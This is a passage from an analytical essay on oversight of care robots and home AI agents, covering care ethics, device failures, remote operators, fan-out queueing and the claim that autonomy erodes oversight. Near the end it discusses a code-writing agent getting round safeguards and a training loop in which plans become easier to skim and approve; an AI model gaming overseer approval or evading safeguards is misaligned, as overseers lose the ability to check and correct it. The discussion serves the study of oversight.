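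A robot that serves only one person also causes problems. Misselhorn thinks this is defensible in a home, because friends and relatives can usually look after themselves. In *Robot Care Ethics Between Autonomy and Vulnerability*, Pirni, Balistreri and colleagues (2021) imagine a fire breaking out just as a patient is about to have guests. Most people would want the robot to help the guests as well as the patient, but Pirni and colleagues find no single correct way to balance the interests of the two.

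Misselhorn hopes her moral avatar will avoid both the Andersons' reliance on experts and the Utilibot's narrow aim. Its designers would start with a list, drawn from Martha Nussbaum and Amartya Sen's capability approach, of things people need to flourish, such as health, bodily integrity and the chance to form their own idea of a good life. Interviews with people who need care would make the list more specific. Each user would then choose between options in scenarios where these values conflict, and the software would infer how she ranks the values. It would keep adjusting the ranking as she approved or overruled its decisions.

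A woman who valued her independence highly and worried little about her health would get fewer reminders, which seems fairer than applying a stranger's weights to her. Misselhorn suggests that an avatar might protect her autonomy better than human carers, who may be tempted to impose their own values.

However, a ranking of her values doesn't show whether tonight's refusal reflects them. If she puts independence first, the avatar has a reason to respect her refusal, even if she refuses because an infection has confused her. Misselhorn intends the avatar for people without cognitive impairment, but someone can be lucid when she trains it and confused three months later. Many likely users already have some impairment. Bioethics Today's *The Promises and Challenges for Ethical Carebots* reports that nearly 22% of Americans aged 65 and over have mild cognitive impairment, and describes research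 on robots to help them with reminders and safety checks.

The avatar is a proposal, so there are no results to weigh against these doubts. Misselhorn concedes that it could misjudge its user's values, and relies on the user to correct it.

### Attentiveness and responsiveness

Defenders of care ethics think that all these designs start in the wrong place. In their view, good care is a response to a particular person, and general principles are too abstract to guide it. The political theorist Joan Tronto divides care into four phases, each with its own moral quality. Yuan, Coghlan and colleagues (2023), in *Ethical Design of Social Robots in Aged Care*, explain them as follows:

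- Attentiveness is noticing what someone needs.
- Responsibility is taking it on oneself to meet the need.
- Competence is meeting it well.
- Responsiveness is finding out how the person has received the care, and noticing any new need.

A dispenser that releases the right tablet on time is competent in a narrow sense. A carer is attentive when he notices a woman steadying herself against the table, and responsive when he realises that his second reminder has only made her more stubborn, and stops. In the Andersons' scheme, her reaction to a reminder affects the decision only if someone has given it a score.

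Aimee van Wynsberghe turned Tronto's theory into a method for designing care robots. Designers first describe the setting, the task, the people involved and the type of robot, then ask how the robot would strengthen or weaken each moral quality. For the dispenser, they would have to consider what happens to the evening visit once nobody has to bring the tablets. Pirni and colleagues doubt that care ethics can guide programmers without principles, and propose two, autonomy and vulnerability.

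Yuan and colleagues used Tronto's four qualities to review 18 studies, published between 2006 and 2022, of humanoid robots in residential aged care. The robots often failed at attentiveness. In one study, an old man told a robot he was worried that a nurse had given him the wrong doses of medicine, and the robot answered dismissively. A woman talked about traumatic memories that a robot's songs had brought back, and it kept playing music that made her sad. In another study, a carer noticed that a robot's wrong answers were confusing the residents, so she answered their questions herself and switched the robot to music, which they enjoyed.

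The review also found benefits. One man liked a robot that greeted him by name every day, because nobody else at the care centre responded to him that way. Robots often cheered residents up, and one that monitored them at night left staff less tired.

Most of these robots had far weaker language skills than current software, so the findings are a poor guide to how attentive a machine could seem now. A system built on a recent language model would probably recognise that the man was worried and answer him kindly. It might even check the dose if it had access to his records. But a kind answer alone would not help him if the nurse had made a mistake.

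Some philosophers think that better software would still not be enough. *Artificial Intelligence and Robotics in Nursing* (2021) identifies touch and presence as the main expressions of caring, and concludes that AI cannot care in this sense, at least for the foreseeable future. Lancaster (2019), in *The robotic touch*, disagrees. She compares a patient who accepts only human nurses with one who chooses nurses by skin colour, and rejects the defence that humans provide better care, since robots could in theory care just as well. The comparison is weaker in practice, because a patient who turns down a robot today is choosing between the robots and nurses that exist. Still, a machine may not need feelings to handle a refused tablet well, but it does need to find out about the dizziness and recognise its importance.

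### Do people lose the skill of caring?

The philosopher Shannon Vallor worries that if machines take over caring for others, people will lose practice in empathy and reciprocity. *Socially assistive robots and meaningful work* (Voinea and Wangmo, 2025) draws on her argument that caring trains empathy, because a carer has to recognise another person's pain, feel it and respond appropriately. Caring also teaches reciprocity, as when children look after parents who once looked after them.

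When a robot takes over an old woman's care, the loss affects her as well as her daughter, because a daughter who has become worse at reading her moods is less able to tell when the robot has misjudged her. The daughter's chance to learn patience would, on its own, be an odd reason to withhold a robot that looked after her mother better than she could.

Robots can stop carers from using their judgement. Yuan and colleagues describe a walking group for people with dementia in which carers normally chose the route according to how the residents were that day and adjusted the pace as they went. When a robot joined the group, the carers had to follow its fixed route and speed. In the Japanese care home where James Wright did his fieldwork, staff had enjoyed inventing activities for residents, and got to know them that way, but had to follow standard programs when they used the humanoid robot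 Pepper. Wright argues that this deskilled them.

Neither case shows that carers had become less capable once the robot was gone. Most of the other research Voinea and Wangmo cite is about workload, job satisfaction and what carers say they fear. Some of it suggests the opposite of Vallor's worry. Two reviews found that robots can reduce physical work, which might leave carers more time to talk to people. Overworked carers can also develop "empathy fatigue", so more caring does not always produce more empathy. Vallor's prediction fits Bainbridge's observation that skills fade without use, but nobody seems to have tested it by measuring carers' judgement before and after they handed over part of their work.

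In the flat, the daughter seems likelier to lose something more specific, her knowledge of how her mother looks and talks when she is well. She learns this by bringing the tablets every evening. If she stops coming, her knowledge could be out of date within months, even if she is as kind and perceptive as ever.

### Sparrow's automated facility

In *Robots in aged care*, Sparrow (2015) imagines an aged-care facility where machines have taken over all the work. It is a long white building between two factories. It has no windows, but screens in the residents' rooms show famous parks and gardens. Beds lift people out, wheelchairs take them to meals, and a machine like a cross between an octopus and a car wash bathes them. Doctors in an Indian call centre treat them through a telemedicine robot, and relatives "visit" through another. The residents chat and laugh with robot companions. Nobody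 except the residents has set foot in the building for five years.

Sparrow, a philosopher, calls this a dystopia. His argument has four steps:

1. How well a person's life goes depends partly on having certain goods, and not only on feeling happy or getting what she wants.
2. Two of these goods are recognition, which means that others acknowledge her as a particular person and a valued member of the community, and respect, which means that her aims count as much as anyone else's.
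3. Both consist of relationships between human beings. A robot can make her believe that she has them, but cannot provide them.
4. People whom only robots look after therefore lack something important, even if they never notice.

He already assumes that the residents are content, so their contentment does not refute him. He even allows that they may be happier than they would be with stressed and sometimes curt human staff. But he argues that happiness is not enough, because strapping people to their beds and keeping them in ecstasy with morphine would be terrible care. People also lower their expectations to suit their circumstances, so a resident may be satisfied because she has stopped hoping for visitors.

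Sparrow's case is convincing for a woman with dementia who thinks the robot is her friend, since she is mistaken about something that probably matters to her. It is weaker for someone who knows what the robots are and prefers them. Sparrow accepts that people may want a robot to bathe them because they find being bathed by another person embarrassing. He replies that they still lose recognition by making this choice, and that they may choose robots only because society has offered them nothing better. That would be a good reason to offer them something better, but it would not show that a resident who prefers the robots is worse off with them than without them.

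The facility does not cut its residents off completely either, because their relatives can still call. If the woman's daughter also visited every afternoon, the robots would do the same work, but the woman would have someone who knew and valued her. Most of the harm in Sparrow's story seems to come from the five years without a visitor.

Sparrow answers that it is naive to expect care providers to spend the money that robots save on more human contact, because they are under pressure to cut costs. He quotes an Australian academic who hoped that technology in clinical care might reduce the number of staff needed by perhaps 5%. This shows that replacing some workers is part of the purpose, but a cut of that size would still leave most of the staff in place. Sparrow also expects robots to spread in institutions before homes, though he thinks that being alone at home with robots could be just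 as bad.

Residents' contentment is also a poor test of whether decisions about their care are good, whether or not Sparrow is right about welfare. A resident whose sedative dose is too high may seem calm and cheerful. The facility has no carer who has known her for a year and might wonder why she no longer argues about dinner.

### The care people actually get

Human carers sometimes judge badly too. One hospital patient spent an hour and a half asking for a urine bottle. Better monitoring would hardly have helped him, since he had already said what he needed. Perhaps the staff were too busy to bring a bottle, or had come to think of a wet bed as a laundry problem. Either way, nobody gave enough weight to what it was like for him to lie there.

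*Robots and Human Dignity* collects other British cases. Some hospital patients soiled themselves because staff ignored their alarm bells for so long. A hidden camera filmed care-home staff washing a woman with Alzheimer's disease without speaking to her, and slapping her. A man with dementia saw 106 different carers in the last year of his life. However kind they were, few can have known him well enough to recognise a refusal that was unusual for him.

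These cases are not typical. England's Care Quality Commission found in 2012/13 that people received safe and respectful care in around 90% of cases, but the other 10% or so, in which care was poor, are too many to leave out of the comparison. A robot would not get tired or angry with the man who needed a bottle. *Robots and Human Dignity* objects that current robots have no real compassion, and that a life spent mostly in their care would be impoverished. That is a good reason not to replace a person's only company with a machine, but it does not count against a robot that brings a bottle, because the man was not asking for company.

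The right standard for judging a care machine depends on the decision. Good care is the better standard for deciding what to design and pay for. In an article discussed by IEET, for instance, the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh lists ten features of good care for judging robots. The care people actually get is the better standard when a family has to decide whether a device would help someone this year, because holding out for an ideal nurse would leave that person waiting for help.

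Actual care can be a very low standard. Sparrow warns that people who face neglect will accept almost anything, so their willingness to use robots is little evidence that robots are good policy. Governments could instead spend the money on better wages for carers. Emmer De Albuquerque Green, in *How concerned should we be about ‘carebots’?*, expects robots to become "care collaborators", but fears that people may lose access to human support if policymakers buy technology without also investing in staff.

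The comparison should also use robots as they are now. In the activities Yuan and colleagues describe, a small humanoid robot called Zora required two carers, one to operate it and the other to look after the residents. Zora could not hold a conversation by itself, so a carer typed what it said, and any judgement in its replies was the carer's.

How much the woman loses by getting her tablet from a dispenser depends on who used to bring it. If a different agency worker came each night for ten minutes, he may have noticed little more about her refusal than the dispenser detects. A regular carer who knew she had never refused before would have asked her why.

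## Intervention: who can stop the system, and in time

Suppose somebody has looked at the case and concluded that the machine is wrong. That person still has to stop it, or undo what it has done. Doing so takes five things:

- Knowledge: the person knows that something is wrong.
- Means: the person has a switch, a command or a tool that stops the system, and it works.
- Time: the person can act before the harm happens.
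- Skill: the person can take over the job once the machine has stopped.
- Standing: the other people involved accept that this person may overrule the system.

Suppose the doctor phones the 82-year-old woman one afternoon and halves her dose of blood-pressure medicine. The dispenser still holds the old tablets, and at eight o'clock it drops one into the cup.

| | The woman | Her daughter | The care worker |
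|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | She heard the doctor but may have forgotten | She has not heard about the call | He will read the doctor's message on Wednesday |
| Means | She can leave the tablet in the cup | She can pause the dispenser from her phone | He can change the schedule from his screen |
| Time | Until she swallows | Until her mother swallows | None, because he reads the message too late |
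| Skill | She can skip a tablet but may struggle to cut one in half | She doesn't know whether no tablet is safer than the old dose | He knows whom to ask |
| Standing | It is her body | She may change the settings but not the dose | He needs the doctor's instruction |

The daughter and the care worker don't know about the change, so the simplest remedy is probably for the doctor's surgery to tell them when it tells the patient. A bigger stop button would not help any of them.

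To prevent harm, someone must notice the problem, decide what to do and reach the controls before the harm happens. A family has hours to cancel a wrong grocery order, but only minutes to deal with a pan of hot oil. Designers can sometimes give people more time by making the system wait, for instance by holding each order for two hours before sending it. The length of the delay should depend on what happens if nobody responds. In Formosa's example of a fall detector, an old woman has ten seconds to find the button that cancels an emergency call. That is very little time, but if she is too slow, the result is an unnecessary ambulance, whereas a longer delay would keep someone who really had fallen waiting longer for help.

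### A dispute over the cooker

Having the right to override a system is different from having the means to do it, as the cooker switch shows. Suppose it cuts the power three times in one week while the woman is making stock. She asks for a way to turn the ring back on herself. Her daughter refuses because she found a pan burnt black on the same ring in the spring.

The daughter can control her mother's cooker because she bought the system and the installer gave her the account, but neither fact justifies that control. If her mother can still make her own decisions, it's up to her how much risk to take when cooking, as it is when she refuses to take a tablet.

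The daughter's best argument is that her mother's choices can endanger other people. A refused tablet harms only the person who refuses it, but a kitchen fire can spread to the flat upstairs, whose occupants never agreed to the risk. This is a good reason to limit the mother's override, but not to give it to the daughter, who has no more right than her mother to speak for the neighbours.

A button beside the cooker could settle most of the dispute. Each press would restore the power for 20 minutes, and the mother could press it as often as she liked. Like the override in Orpwood's smart home, it would let the resident undo the machine's action. It would also show that someone was in the kitchen, correcting the switch's error. The arrangement would fail if she began pressing the button without remembering what was on the ring. Mother and daughter should therefore agree in advance who will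 decide when this has happened, preferably someone other than the daughter, such as the doctor.

If a mother and daughter who share control of a home system haven't agreed whose commands take priority, the software's default rule applies. If the rule is that the latest command wins, the daughter can turn off from her office what her mother has just turned on, and her mother can turn it back on, over and over. If the account holder has priority and the daughter holds the account, her commands always override her mother's. An engineer who knew nothing about the household may have chosen the rule for convenience.

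### When the controls fail too

Even an owner with a clear right to intervene may find that the controls do not work. In December 2015, Nest sent its learning thermostats a software update (version 5.1.3, according to The Register, 2016). A bug in the update stayed hidden for about two weeks. In January, thermostats across the United States stopped responding, many with drained batteries, and could no longer turn on the heating.

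*Nest Thermostat Glitch Leaves Users in the Cold* (2016), a New York Times column republished by NDTV, describes how its writer was woken at four in the morning by his baby's crying. He had set the thermostat to 70°F (21°C), but it was off, and the baby's room was at 64°F (18°C).

He had the knowledge, time and standing to intervene, but means and skill were a problem because the broken thermostat was also the control panel for the heating. Restarting it could take nine steps. The owner had to detach it from the wall, charge it by USB cable for 15 minutes, put it back, press a series of buttons and charge it again for at least an hour. A customer who was travelling could do none of this. Nest offered to send an electrician to people who could not manage the restart, and said it had fixed the problem for 99.5% of customers. Another owner, whose thermostat had failed similarly in November,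 gave up after more than an hour on hold and bought a mechanical one for about $25.

A fault in another company's computers can also leave people unable to control a device in their home. At around 3 a.m. Eastern time on 20 October 2025, part of Amazon Web Services, which rents computing power to other companies, went down. Eight Sleep sells heated and cooled mattress covers whose app relied on that service. BNN Bloomberg's *Smart bed company reveals new outage mode after AWS crash* (2025) quotes a user whose girlfriend's side of the bed was stuck at 110°F (43°C). Other people could not lower a raised bed. One woman unplugged her bed, according to 404 Media's *The AWS Outage Bricked People's $2,700 Smartbeds*.

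Amazon reported that its services were back to normal by 6:01 that evening, but some beds stayed faulty for longer. On Tuesday, Eight Sleep began sending out an "outage mode" that connects the app directly to the bed by Bluetooth, so users can switch the bed on or off, change the temperature and flatten the base without the internet. Since the company could add this in about a day, the beds presumably had the necessary hardware all along. A user had already complained of a similar outage in June.

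Much of the evidence for both failures comes from annoyed customers, who describe bad nights rather than injuries. Most of them could get up, find a socket or drive to a hardware shop. The same bed could be dangerous for someone who cannot sit up unaided.

A humanoid can be harder to unplug. Footage from the World Robot Conference in Beijing in August 2026 shows one thrashing on the floor. RIA Novosti's *В Пекине гуманоидный робот начал валяться на полу, как "капризный ребенок"* (2026) credits a video report by the Chinese portal Cnwest. According to NDTV's *Robot Malfunctions And Suffers 'Seizure' At China Conference*, the robot's remote link had reportedly failed, and engineers who tried to hold it down seemed to struggle to switch it off. An opinion column in Mint claims, without giving a source, that they had to pin it down to do so. Although the video is good evidence that they held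 the robot, it is weak evidence that they had no other way to stop it. If the stop command used the same link as the steering commands, the engineers would have lost both when the link failed.

### When stopping is dangerous

Mint columnist Mala Bhargava wants every home robot to have a physical switch that cuts the power to its movements and works without Wi-Fi or an app. That would suit a vacuum cleaner, or a humanoid thrashing on the floor. Other machines are dangerous if they just stop, so they need a safe fallback state, which is something they do automatically after a failure or a stop command to keep people safe until help arrives.

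Stopping a robot can be dangerous when it is holding someone. Ticong (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Grabs Student in China, Fueling Public Demo Safety Concerns*, reports that a humanoid performing at a Chinese university pulled a student into a hug, and staff had to pull it away. The student was presumably standing unaided, so letting go would have been safe. It would not be safe for a robot that has lifted the 82-year-old woman halfway from her bed to a wheelchair. If the power fails and its joints go limp, she falls, and if its brakes lock instead, she is left hanging, perhaps with an arm pressing on her chest.

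The safe fallback for a robot holding a person is to keep hold of her, lower her slowly onto the nearest suitable surface and then open its arms. This needs reserve power, so a switch that cuts all power at once would prevent it. The robot also needs a release that a bystander can work by hand, in case the lowering fails.

If something goes wrong with one of Tau's cleaning robots, a remote technician can trigger a safety mode in which the robot lies down on the floor, the company's chief executive told CBS News. This makes sense because a standing robot can topple. It also matters that the robot stays down. Ken Goldberg warns that a fallen humanoid may hit someone nearby as it thrashes around trying to get up. But lying down would be a poor response for a robot carrying a pan of boiling water or standing over a person who had fallen.

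*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies of humanoid safety. Most dealt with physical safety, including ways to keep control after a fall or a hardware failure. Sárosi also found that safety standards lag behind the technology, so a buyer cannot assume that a robot on sale has a fallback suited to frail people.

An insulin pump can harm its wearer if it stops, or if it keeps running on a faulty sensor reading. Pumps use fast-acting insulin, so when one stops, the wearer has no long-acting dose to fall back on. Within hours, glucose rises and acids called ketones build up in the blood, which can be fatal. If the pump keeps adjusting doses to a sensor that wrongly reads high, it may deliver enough insulin to cause severely low blood glucose.

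The pump usually falls back by stopping its automatic adjustments and returning to a fixed background rate that the doctor and patient chose earlier. It also sounds an alarm, and the wearer checks her glucose with a finger prick. If the pump itself breaks, the fallback is an insulin pen in the fridge and someone who knows how much to inject.

For heating in winter, "off" is the dangerous state. The New York Times column described the risk to old and ill people in freezing houses, and the risk of pipes bursting in empty weekend homes. A few degrees above freezing will protect the pipes in an empty cottage, but a frail person needs about 18°C. A basic mechanical thermostat, wired in beside the smart one and set according to who lives there, could maintain the right temperature without a battery or a network.

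The fallback should also tell somebody that it has taken over, or it could camouflage the failure in the way Bainbridge warned about.

### Operators outside the home

In some households, nobody has the skill to take over from a robot. Remote operators can take over instead, which moves oversight out of the home. Tau and 1X both offer remote operators, but on different terms.

Tau's technicians stay connected for the whole visit, wearing VR goggles and trying to keep people from coming too close to the robot. Their oversight is continuous, at least for what the cameras can see.

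NEO's owner schedules a session and then admits a 1X employee by voice or phone. According to SMARTmania, this employee works in the United States and looks through two wide-angle cameras at about adult eye height. An owner with a VR headset can also steer the robot from anywhere. BGR adds that the employee can hear through the robot, that the robot's ears light up blue during a session, and that the owner can end the session at any time.

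In these sessions, a 1X expert takes over NEO for difficult chores, but only when the owner asks. This requirement protects against unwanted remote access better than against accidents. If NEO knocked someone over while tidying alone, there would be no session booked for that moment, and the service does not otherwise provide anyone to notice trouble.

Both companies want to make the operators unnecessary. Bernt Børnich, who runs 1X, aims for full autonomy but has set no date, and says that reaching it depends on data from customers' homes. If Tau withdraws its technicians in 2028 or 2029 as planned, someone else, most obviously the customer, will need a way to trigger the safety mode.

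Until then, safety depends on an operator being able to see inside the home, which is also the main objection to the system. Tau records video to train its AI, and Goldberg points out that the cameras may capture receipts and bills. Koch replies that Tau has "full control" over the data because it built the cameras, network and computers itself. That may reassure customers who fear hackers, but it doesn't address concerns about how Tau itself uses the recordings.

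Privacy measures can also weaken oversight. 1X promises to blur people in the operator's view, which would make it harder to tell from someone's face that they were in pain. SMARTmania notes that the operator could still see letters on the table. Owners can also declare rooms such as the bathroom off limits, but the robot then cannot clean there or reach a person who has slipped. Tau's operators cannot hear the room, so a customer behind the robot who shouts "stop" has to get their attention some other way.

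For a cleaning visit of a few hours with an adult at home, the operator is probably worth having, because the robot is heavy and clumsy and the customer can put the bills in a drawer first. A care robot that lives with someone would expose far more of her life, and having an operator watch all the time would be hard to justify. It would be better if an operator connected only when the robot got stuck or the person called for help. The household would have more privacy, but help would be delayed while the operator worked out what was happening.

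Who controls the connection also matters. 1X gives that control to the owner, who in the flat would be the daughter. From her office, she could let a stranger operate the robot in her mother's living room. Her mother would learn of it from the robot's ears turning blue, provided someone had told her what the colour meant. People in Yang and colleagues' study expected to feel little control over a robot steered by a third party, even though they were imagining themselves as its user.

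### How many robots one operator can watch

Employing one operator per robot is expensive. Tau hopes to do 1,000 cleanings a week in San Francisco by 2027. If each visit lasts two hours, someone must watch the robots for 2,000 hours a week. That would take 50 full-time operators, whose wages have to come out of the $30 an hour that customers pay. Companies therefore have a strong reason to give each operator several robots.

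Roboticists call the number of robots that one person can handle the fan-out:

fan-out = (time a robot works unattended ÷ attention time per robot) + 1

The formula comes from Olsen and Goodrich's *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*. They call the first quantity neglect time, which is how long a robot can work without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable minimum. If a robot works alone for nine minutes and then needs one minute of help, it takes up one minute of the operator's time in every ten, so one operator can run 9 ÷ 1 + 1 = 10 robots.

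These ten robots use up all of the operator's time, and the schedule works only if they need help in strict rotation. When two need it at once, one of them has to wait. Robots in ten different homes would not take turns so neatly. Suppose instead that they ask for help at random, with the same averages of nine minutes and one minute, and that the operator helps one at a time. A standard queueing calculation, which also lets the length of each intervention vary at random, gives these results:

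| Robots per operator | Share of the time the operator is busy | Average wait before help begins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | None |
| 2 | 20% | 6 seconds |
| 5 | 48% | 31 seconds |
| 10 | 83% | 2 minutes |

With ten robots, the operator is idle for a sixth of the shift, yet robots that need help wait two minutes on average because their requests bunch together. That delay matters a great deal if a robot's gripper has closed on somebody's fingers, a risk Goldberg mentions, though it hardly matters if the robot is stuck at the edge of a rug.

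The formula is also too generous to companies, because attention time does not stay at one minute as robots are added. Olsen and Wood (2004), in *Fan-out*, divide it into four parts:

- checking all the robots and choosing which one to help
- remembering what that robot was doing
- working out a solution
- giving the command

The first part takes longer with more robots, and so does the second if the robots are in different situations. If the total rises from one minute to two, the fan-out drops from 10 to 5.5. The second part would probably be especially slow with cleaning robots in ten unfamiliar kitchens.

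Olsen and Wood also found that people did not leave simulated search robots alone for as long as the robots could have managed. They redirected a robot when they saw it heading for a dead end, or gave it short tasks because they didn't trust it with long ones. *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) builds this into a model that separates how long a robot can work by itself from how long the operator thinks it can. The further apart these are, the fewer robots a person can handle. In the experiment that tested the model, the two most common older formulas overestimated how many robots people could handle.

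A more basic problem for home use is that neglect time measures how well a robot does its task, not whether it is endangering anyone. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a robot can seem to make rapid progress while heading into a dead end. A humanoid could likewise vacuum a carpet well while its cable tightened around a woman's ankle, and by the formula, it would need no attention.

The queueing calculation also assumes that robots run into trouble independently. The thermostats and beds failed in many homes at once because of a single update or outage. If a bad update stopped all ten robots together, an operator who needed a minute for each would reach the last household after nine minutes, and until then that household's safety would depend on its robot's fallback state.

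## The argument that autonomy slides into lack of oversight

People can miss a machine's mistake, misjudge it or find that they can't stop it, and any of these can happen by itself. Some critics of autonomy suspect a common cause. On their view, handing a task to a machine starts a process that removes its overseers one by one, although nobody ever decides that the machine should run unsupervised. The argument has five premises:

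1. People give machines autonomy so that they can stop attending to a task.
2. As a machine proves reliable, they check it less.
3. People who check less get worse at noticing and correcting its errors.
4. Families and care providers then withdraw the people who could have stepped in.
5. A right to override a machine is not oversight if nobody is in a position to use it.

In the 82-year-old woman's flat, the loss of oversight might take two years. In the first month, her daughter reads every notification and comes round most evenings. By the second year, the daughter opens the app once a week and no longer remembers what the tablets look like. The care company has dropped the evening visit because it has had no complaints. Although the daughter can still pause the dispenser from her phone, she would no longer know when to do it.

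Premise 1 is true of most household machines, though people also wear insulin pumps to get better glucose control. Premise 5 follows from the meaning of oversight, which includes being able to intervene. Most of the dispute is therefore about premises 2, 3 and 4.

### Three versions of the argument

People who say that autonomy leads to a lack of oversight may be making quite different claims, and different evidence would count against each.

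| Version | Claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | An autonomous machine is simply one that nobody oversees | A machine that acts alone while somebody oversees it |
| Causal (premises 2 and 3) | Reliable machines make their overseers less attentive and less skilled | Overseers who are still alert and capable after years with a reliable machine |
| Institutional (premise 4) | Providers and families withdraw people once a machine can do the task | Providers and families who visit as often as before |

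The conceptual version of the argument fails because people can oversee machines that act on their own, as the wearers of insulin pumps do. Oversight can also be missing where there is no autonomy. For example, nobody is overseeing an old electric heater with a single switch if its owner leaves it running in an empty flat.

Treating autonomy and lack of oversight as the same thing also leads to absurd conclusions about ordinary improvements. Melkas, Judl and colleagues (2025), in *Sustainability of Digital Home Care and Health Care Services*, describe medicine robots in Finland that alert a care professional if a client doesn't take a dose, the power fails or someone tries to break in. On the conceptual version of the argument, connecting those alarms would make a robot less autonomous, even though it would still release the same tablets at the same times.

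### The case against fully autonomous agents

Some researchers would avoid the problem by not building the most autonomous systems. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) rank software agents on five levels by how much control the AI model has. The table applies these levels to the home.

| Level | What the model decides | An example from the home |
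|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about what the program does next | It summarises the day's sensor readings |
| Router | Which prepared path the program takes | It sends an alert to the daughter or to the care company |
| Tool call | Which function to run, and with what inputs | It orders milk and chooses how much |
| Multi-step agent | What to do next and when to stop | It keeps the kitchen stocked for a month |
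| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | It writes a program that locks the front door whenever the cooker is on |

Mitchell and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face reviewed research and marketing material and listed benefits and risks under 14 values, such as accuracy, privacy and efficiency. For some values, more autonomy brought both benefits and risks. For example, an agent that does more saves its user more time if it is accurate, but leaves her more mistakes to fix if it is not. For safety, security and privacy, they judged that greater autonomy increased the risk.

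"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" argues against agents that write and run their own code, because at the four lower levels of autonomy developers control what an agent can run and can, for instance, block it from contacting outsiders. An agent that writes its own programs might get round a safeguard in a way nobody foresaw. The paper finds no clear benefit from this level of autonomy and recommends semi-autonomous systems, over which people keep some control. It also cites a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles and bomber crews rushed to their stations. People found the error by comparing different warning systems.

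The missile case is a good reason to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons, but it is only one case. The rest of the analysis relies on the researchers' reading of the literature rather than on a count of accidents. Developers now routinely use agents that write and run code, often within set limits, so it has become harder to argue that this ability has no clear benefit.

A bigger problem with using the scale in homes is that it doesn't measure how much harm a system can do or whether anyone is watching it. An insulin pump can kill its wearer without writing any code, while an agent that writes a small program to sort recipes would be at the top of the scale but is unlikely to do anything worse than lose a recipe. Banning code-writing agents from homes might prevent some strange failures, but it would not prevent the loss of oversight, because an agent that only restocks the kitchen can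 also go unwatched for a year.

### When checking stops being worthwhile

Premise 2 doesn't require anyone to be lazy. Checking an action is worthwhile if

error rate × chance of catching the error × loss from the error > cost of the check

Suppose an agent orders the woman's groceries and a wrong order costs her £20. Her daughter checks every order, which takes 50p worth of her time, and catches 90% of the wrong ones. If 5% of orders are wrong, a check saves 0.05 × 0.9 × £20 = 90p on average, which is more than it costs. If the agent improves and only 1% of orders are wrong, a check saves 18p on average, which is less than it costs. The daughter should stop checking once the error rate falls below about 2.8%.

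| Error rate | Does she check? | Loss from uncaught errors, per order | Cost of checking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Yes | £0.10 | £0.50 | £0.60 |
| 5% | No | £1.00 | £0 | £1.00 |
| 1% | Yes | £0.02 | £0.50 | £0.52 |
| 1% | No | £0.20 | £0 | £0.20 |

The agent now makes a fifth as many mistakes, but uncaught mistakes cost the family twice as much, up from 10p to 20p an order. The family is still better off overall, because the total cost has fallen from 60p to 20p an order. If wrong groceries were the only risk, nobody would need to prevent this slide into lack of oversight.

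Suppose one order in 2,000 also contains something that reacts dangerously with the woman's medicine, and the hospital stay costs £10,000. If the daughter is in practice and catches 90% of these orders too, checking is worth another £4.50 per order, nine times the 50p it costs. But if after a year without checking she has forgotten which foods to look for and would catch only 5%, checking for the dangerous order is worth 25p. Even if she still caught 90% of the ordinary mistakes, the two benefits would add up to 43p, less than a check costs, so giving up would then be rational.

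It is also expensive. The expected loss is £5.20 per order without checks, compared with £1.02 with a practised overseer, including the cost of her time. The daughter may never learn this from experience, because if the agent places one order a day, there is an 83% chance that a year will pass without a dangerous order.

These numbers are invented, and the trap depends on how much skill the overseer loses. If the overseer caught the same share of both kinds of error, checking would still be worthwhile as long as that share stayed above about 10%. In the flight-simulation experiments, people supervising automation reported between a quarter and half of its errors. But a rare error may be much harder to recognise than a common one, because the overseer has had no practice at spotting it.

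There is evidence that people also check a system less when it is better. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a study by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with a high-quality AI read résumés less carefully, and performed worse, than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one. It also cites a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists' accuracy in reading mammograms fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45% when they received wrong suggestions they believed came from an AI. Experience reduced the effect but did not remove it. The recruiters' behaviour supports premise 2. The radiologists' errors show that experts defer to bad advice, but they don't show the decline in skill over time that premise 3 requires.

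### "Oversight degrades the overseer"

Two of the researchers who made the case against full autonomy have since argued that human control is itself unreliable. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) claim that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that prolonged use of AI weakens the abilities people need to supervise it.

The argument starts with the user's workload, because she has to pursue her own goal and supervise the agent at the same time. The agent produces plans, actions and explanations faster than she can read them, and it keeps asking for permission, so approval fatigue sets in. People then take shortcuts. Experienced programmers, for instance, relied on an agent's plan to predict what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Over time, people who leave the work to a machine get less practice at looking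 for evidence and questioning conclusions. Beginners may never learn the task well enough to supervise the machine.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi also describe how training could make this worse:

1. A tired overseer approves a plan because it reads well.
2. The developer counts the approval as a success and uses it to train the next version.
3. That version produces plans that are more confident and easier to skim.
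4. The overseer reads them even less carefully.

This can happen without anyone intending it, whenever a company measures approval and assumes that approval means somebody has looked. The researchers present the loop only as a possibility and don't document a product that has gone through all four steps.

Their slogan also conflates two problems. People lose skill when they no longer do a task, and they lose attention when they supervise for too long. The daughter who never sorts tablets has the skill problem, and practice would help her. A care worker facing alerts from 40 clients has the attention problem and would benefit from fewer alerts. Neither remedy would solve the other problem. Much of the evidence for lost skill comes from people who used AI to do their work, such as writing essays, so it doesn't show that overseeing a machine is itself harmful.

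Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi answer three opposing views, one of which is that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they learned how far to trust search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions, and that agents are improving too quickly for people to keep up. The difference between results and actions is real, but they rely partly on users' recent accounts of their own flagging attention, which can't show how the same people will cope in five years.

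Proponents of this argument partly agree that better explanations and records will solve the problem, but point out that a tired person won't read an explanation carefully, and that a wrong explanation can increase misplaced trust. Better software also can't give an overseer a break or a colleague to take over.

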